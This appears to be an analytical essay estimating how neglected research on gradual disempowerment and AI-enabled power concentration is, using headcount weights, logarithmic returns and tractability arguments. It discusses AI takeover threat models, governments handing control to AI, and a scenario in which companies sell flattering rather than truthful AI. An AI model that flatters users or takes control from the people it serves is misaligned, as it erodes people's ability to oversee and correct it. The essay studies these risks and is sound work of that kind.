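Doubling the number of economists from 700 to 1,400 raises the total from 50 to 85. Increasing the weight from 0.5% to 20% raises the total from 20 to 215. Doubling either has the same effect in the formula, but we know much less about the weight. Reasonable people could disagree about it by a factor of 40, while a careful search of university departments might settle the number of economists to within a factor of two.

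Even a small weight matters when the older field is large. If each economist counted as 1.5% of an FTE, 1,000 economists would contribute as much as all 15 dedicated FTEs. Anyone who claims that only a handful of people work on structural risk is therefore assuming that the average weight is well below 1.5%, or that indirect work shouldn't count.

The same adjustment should apply to any field used for comparison. Technical alignment also benefits from older work, such as computer security and general research on how neural networks learn. Counting economists toward the structural total but not computer scientists toward the alignment total would make the gap look too small.

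A single total can also hide gaps. If nearly all of the 50 extra FTEs in the first example studied labour's share of income, the third claim would be well covered, but the sixth would still have almost no one working on it. Better wage estimates wouldn't fill that gap. A separate total for each claim would be more informative.

### How to estimate a weight

The easiest way to start is to take a random sample of papers on automation and count how many cite work on gradual disempowerment or the intelligence curse. Restrepo's chapter would count, because it cites Drago and Laine. But *Automation and Repression* cites neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Carvalho in its introduction, and its authors write that they know of no earlier economic analysis of the issues. A citation count could therefore miss one of the most relevant papers in economics.

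Disempowerment researchers' citations of older fields measure contact between the fields better than they measure relevance. For example, Kulveit and colleagues support their discussion of oil states with a single book from 1987, although hundreds of later studies exist. Most of those studies may add little to the argument, or Kulveit and colleagues may not have read them.

A blind rating by experts would be slower but more convincing. The organisers could remove names and journals from a random sample of abstracts, then ask economists, political scientists and disempowerment researchers how much each paper would help confirm or refute one of the six claims. Including a few papers of known relevance would show whether the raters were paying attention. Raters would still disagree about some papers. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), for example, models how automation affects tax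 revenue and public services across the EU, but its aim is to find out whether budget deficits will grow. Researchers studying whether states will still need taxpayers could use much of the same model, so one rater might give the paper 10% and another 50%.

Even a sample of 200 papers would help. If raters judged 10 of them relevant, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. With 1,000 economists, the total would be between about 42 and 105 FTEs, which is still a wide range but much narrower than 20 to 215.

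A third approach is to test whether a field's methods still work when AI does nearly everything. One could take a sample of published models, set the need for human labour close to zero and check whether their results still make sense. Acemoglu and colleagues combined standard models of automation and revolt with few changes, which suggests that these methods transfer well. A model of coups in which each soldier wonders what the others will do transfers badly to an army of machines that obey one person. It would transfer better if the machines answered to several rival commanders, so the weight given to coup research depends partly on how governments choose to automate their forces.

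## Does a small field mean that extra work is worth more?

On the usual assumptions, the next person to join research on structural risk would do between 2 and 50 times as much good as the next person in technical alignment. But that advantage could shrink or disappear if structural risk is harder to reduce, less likely to cause a catastrophe, or about to attract many more researchers.

### The usual calculation

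The calculation starts from diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt gives the standard formula, in which the benefit B grows with the logarithm of the resources R:

**B = k × ln(R) + constant**

The value of one more unit of resources is the slope of this curve, k ÷ R, where k combines scale and solvability. Every doubling adds the same benefit, so growing from 10 people to 20 does as much good as growing from 600 to 1,200.

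If k is the same for both fields, it cancels out and only the headcounts matter. The table compares technical safety, at 600 FTEs, with three possible sizes for the structural field.

| Structural FTEs | Calculation | Value of the next person, compared with technical safety |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 600 ÷ 12 | 50 times |
| 36 | 600 ÷ 36 | 17 times |
| 300 | 600 ÷ 300 | 2 times |

The first two sizes come from estimates of how many people work on extreme power concentration, and the third allows generously for economists and political scientists. The advantage also shrinks as people join. If the field grew from 12 to 36 people, the next person's advantage would fall from 50 to 17.

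Cotton-Barratt explains why it is reasonable to guess that the benefit from a whole research field grows with the logarithm of the work done. For example, if a field has ten questions that take a person-year each, ten that take 10 person-years and ten that take 100, researchers who start with the easiest will finish the first ten after 10 person-years, the next ten after another 100 and the last ten after another 1,000. If hard questions are no more valuable than easy ones on average, each set of ten produces the same benefit as the previous set but takes ten times the work.

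The result is similar if researchers choose the questions with the most benefit per unit of effort. If they work on every question at once, returns can fall more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, doubling the total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units divides the value of the next unit by 1.4 rather than 2.

The reasoning also holds only if no single discovery is worth far more than the others, which may not be true for structural risk. A reliable way to keep governments responsive to citizens they no longer need could be worth more than everything else in the field. Effort would then bring little benefit until someone found such a way.

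A headcount also covers only one year, while R stands for all the work done so far. The true ratio could be above 50, because structural research has only recently gone by its current names, but it could be far lower if older work on democracy and automation is counted.

### Are the two problems equally solvable?

The calculation assumes, without showing, that k is the same for both fields. This is its weakest assumption, because we know much less about scale and solvability than about headcounts.

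*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers a partial defence. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less solvable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Few solvable problems are that hard. A problem ten times more solvable would need only one doubling to be solved, and such problems are rare. Most problems should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the average in either direction.

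Even if this is right, it leaves a 100-fold range, wide enough to cancel a 50-fold advantage. The 80,000 Hours scoring table allows an even wider range, from problems that doubling the effort would solve completely to problems where it would solve 0.01%.

Some problems fall outside the 100-fold range because nobody has a plan for attacking them. The mathematician Richard Hamming said this was why his colleagues at Bell Labs didn't work on time travel, teleportation or antigravity. All three are extremely neglected, but that is no reason for a physicist to work on them.

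Neglect can be a sign of low solvability. One commenter on the 100-fold argument investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and rejected it because there seemed to be no organisations to fund. Such obstacles may be temporary, but donors who ignore them will overestimate what they can achieve with the next dollar.

80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a good guide only if others neglect a problem for bad reasons. Some bad reasons are plausible here. AI companies gain little from studying how their products weaken people's influence, and the subject falls between economics, political science and computer science. 80,000 Hours lists new fields and fields between disciplines among those that universities are most likely to overlook. But researchers may also have a good reason to avoid the subject, because it is hard to tell whether an answer is right.

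We also don't know how to weigh the lack of past attempts. Many people have tried and failed to solve famous problems, which is some evidence that those problems are hard. We have less evidence of that kind about structural risk, so the first serious attempts could teach us a lot about how solvable it is, even if they fail.

### Very small fields may have increasing returns

Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic formula can break down near the beginning or end of a field, and a field of 12 people is near the beginning. Feng argues that returns in most areas follow an S-shaped curve, in which extra effort achieves little at first, then much more as the area grows, and less again once it matures. Solar energy, one of his examples, receives huge investment and few people would call it neglected, but it was still growing rapidly, with no obvious decline in returns.

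Research could follow the same pattern. The first few people in a field have few colleagues to check their work, no agreed terms and hardly any jobs to offer students. A newcomer may spend months sorting out confusions that researchers in a larger field would already have resolved.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the value of the next person rises in proportion to the field's size until the field has 50 people, then follows the k ÷ R rule. In a field of 12, the next person would be worth about three times as much as in technical safety, instead of the 50 times that the k ÷ R rule alone gives. In a field of 36, they would be worth about nine times as much, so the larger of these two fields would be the better one to join.

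80,000 Hours thinks returns usually diminish across a whole problem area. It allows that they might increase at very small scales, but considers this more likely within an organisation than across a problem area. The first few people may also bring in others. A commenter on the 100-fold argument noted that early work can be valuable mainly because it leads to later spending. If so, a funder who can hire 30 people at once may have a much better opportunity than one person deciding whether to change careers.

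### Is gradual disempowerment less likely?

A field may be small because the risk is less likely than others. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though technical alignment has been solved are about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He describes the post as rough notes written after a couple of days' thought.

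Davidson's reasons concern the economy, culture and the state in turn:

- **Economy:** People who own capital would still have an income after wages disappeared, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money themselves, people could tax it.
- **Culture:** AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money would still decide what to pay for.
- **State:** The few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them. They would have every reason to cooperate before they lost control.

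Kulveit replied that ownership and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them, so people would rely on the state even more than they do now. He also argued that culture shapes what people want, so controlling demand offers little protection. And the person nominally in charge of an institution often serves it rather than directing it. For example, British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much they collect or how it is spent.

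Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I lost a war and was executed, and later kings gave up powers partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. On this reading, the history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual loss of influence.

These arguments leave the probability very uncertain. Davidson also tried to make the strongest case for gradual disempowerment and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, users prefer AI that flatters them, and no country lets another's AI inspect its systems closely enough to check that it is keeping its promises. He still thought such large cultural changes were unlikely.

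Davidson's guess is not a good reason to divide the 50-fold advantage by ten. He considers extreme power concentration, which the field of 12 works on, one of the more likely risks. He also finds gradual disempowerment much more convincing if most people lose influence while a few owners and officials keep it, and that version is still a structural risk.

The tenfold discount applies only to research on how everyone could lose power even if alignment is solved. If five FTEs work on that, the next person's advantage is 120 based on headcounts alone and 12 after the discount. If 60 people do, the advantage falls from 10 to 1. The probability and the headcount must therefore refer to the same scenarios.

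### Will other people do the work later?

A field that is small now may not stay small. Davidson points out that an AI takeover or a coup could be over before anyone could respond, whereas gradual disempowerment would unfold slowly enough for people to study it as it happened and respond more effectively than they can today. He sees this as a reason to postpone the work.

A researcher at Forethought has expressed similar doubts, expecting people to foresee and prevent the bad scenarios, especially with advanced AI to help. The researcher also thought that some of the likelier outcomes might be strange rather than bad, and that it would be hard to steer history away from the bad ones. A critic replied that many people in AI safety were already failing to foresee structural problems. Foreseeing them might not be enough either, because each company or country can have a reason to continue even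 when all of them would be better off if they all stopped. The critic also objected to assuming that others will deal with any real problem, since everyone could assume the same.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that failures also spread between the economy, the state and culture. If they are right, by the time the harm is obvious, the people who want to stop it may have lost much of the power they need.

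The logarithmic formula accounts for future work if R includes all the effort people will make before it is too late. Suppose 600 people work on technical safety for 15 years, a total of 9,000 person-years. Suppose also that 12 people work on structural risk for five years, and then 500 people work on it for the next ten because its harms have become visible. The structural total is 5,060 person-years. An extra person-year would then be worth only 1.8 times as much in structural research as in technical safety, even though technical safety currently has 50 times as many people.

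But nobody knows whether the 500 people will arrive. If they don't, 12 people will do only 180 person-years of work over the 15 years, and the advantage will stay at 50. The next table averages the two outcomes for different chances of growth.

| Chance that 500 people join after five years | Expected advantage of structural work now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 times |
| 50% | 26 times |
| 90% | 7 times |
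| 100% | 1.8 times |

These inputs are invented, but others would give a similar pattern. Even a 90% chance that the field will grow leaves a sizeable advantage, because early work matters most if the field never grows. Someone would have to be nearly certain of growth to dismiss the advantage for that reason.

Late work may also achieve less. If the 500 people arrive after the public has lost much of its influence, and each achieves a tenth as much, their 5,000 person-years count as 500. The structural total is then 560, and the advantage is 16 even if the 500 people are certain to come. The case for starting early depends on how quickly people lose the ability to respond.

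Starting early doesn't guarantee success. A few well-funded people in 1990 might have foreseen that online misinformation would become a political problem, but they would have known nothing about social media platforms and might have proposed useless remedies. Researchers studying structural risk face a similar problem if they design detailed policies for institutions that don't exist yet. Early work is more likely to stay useful if it identifies what to measure or protects people's ability to change course later.

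### Could aligned AI solve the problem?

Aligned AI could do much of the future work. Davidson imagines millions of superintelligent systems working on alignment for years, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. He therefore doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. If it were aligned well enough to help, it would improve the alignment of later systems. Otherwise, the main danger would be a more familiar kind of AI takeover.

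He also questions whether handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad. A well-aligned system might be less selfish and better informed than the officials it replaced, and refusing its help could be a serious mistake.

Kulveit replied by asking whom the system would be aligned with. If government AI serves the state as an institution, people may end up approving decisions they don't really control. If it serves the president personally, a republic could become a dictatorship. In either case the system might work as its designers intended, so better technical alignment wouldn't settle who should have power.

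There is also a commercial obstacle. As part of his strongest case for the risk, Davidson describes companies that know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and governments prefer advice that justifies their plans. He thinks this is possible but unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful about things people can check, and this honesty may carry over to other subjects.

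If aligned AI would do most of the work on structural risk, technical alignment research would also be one of the best ways to reduce that risk. That would raise k for technical work and narrow the gap between the fields. People would still need to do some work without waiting for the AI, such as deciding which people and institutions should have access to it and whose instructions it should follow.

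### Highly neglected, but not for everyone

We can conclude little from neglectedness alone. For example, 80,000 Hours gives the neglected problem of extreme power concentration its highest priority, but advises most people to bear the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly.

Under the formula, the next person's work is worth k ÷ R only if that person can find something useful to do. This may be hard, because few jobs exist and researchers have so far done too little for 80,000 Hours to be confident about directing large numbers of people to any particular solution.

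The other reason is that the work could backfire. Publishing a detailed account of how a small group might seize power could give such a group ideas. Public warnings could also start a scramble for power among people who think their rivals are about to take it. And a safeguard against one group can help another. For example, more government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for an official.

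A small field magnifies harm as well as benefit. If k is negative, meaning the work does more harm than good on average, the next person in a field of 12 does 50 times as much damage as they would in an equally harmful field of 600. One commenter on the 100-fold argument reported that Luke Muehlhauser, who has made grants in AI governance, thought almost all the interventions he examined were as likely to do harm as good. If that is also true of structural work, choosing projects carefully matters more than the size of the field.

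80,000 Hours suggests using less adversarial language and choosing work that would be hard to misuse. It considers transparency rules and alignment audits safer than detailed models of how a power grab might happen. This creates a trade-off for the field, because such models are central to the narrow count, while audits often belong mainly to technical alignment.

80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who are well placed to help, and tells them that working on power concentration is "pretty likely to be your best option". A constitutional lawyer with good judgement and experience in government might do far more than the average newcomer, while a talented interpretability researcher might do far less by switching. Differences in personal fit can easily be as large as a ratio of 17 or 50, which compares average people in two fields.

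### Public attention in late 2026

If public attention leads to more research, the field may soon be less neglected. The subject became much more prominent in the last months of 2026. On 19 October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* covered gradual disempowerment by name. Philanthropy helped pay for some of this attention, since the reporter held a fellowship from a nonprofit that supports journalism about AI.

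Later that month, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard on what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry largely accept that AI will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He argued that they accept this because it seems inevitable, not because they think it is good. He published a version of the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus*.

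If Ball is right, fatalism may help explain why the field is small. People who believe that nothing can change an outcome have little reason to study how to prevent it. That would be a bad reason for neglect unless the outcome is inevitable, and few people have tested whether it is.

The argument then became a public dispute between companies. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman had both spoken in favour of human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, as Castro (2026) reported in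 *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Marshall's *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (2026), an opinion article, appeared in Time on 1 December.

This is attention rather than research. The executives were mainly arguing about whether people should hand over control, which is a question about values. Researchers studying structural risk also need to know how people might lose control without anyone choosing to give it up, and how to prevent that. For example, a company can sincerely promise to keep people in charge and still sell products that lead its customers to replace their staff.

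Some of the attention may still turn into research. In September, before the dispute, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Roger Myerson published *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argued that AI could concentrate global power and undermine political institutions unless people strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. He called current predictions about AI's social effects informed speculation, but other scholars can test a specific proposal like his.

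The publicity should raise estimates of future effort, though the size of the increase is a guess. In the invented example above, raising the chance of growth from 50% to 90% would cut the advantage of working now on structural risk from 26 to 7. Three months of news coverage seems too little to justify such a large change. New research posts, grants and doctoral projects in 2027 would be much better evidence of growth.
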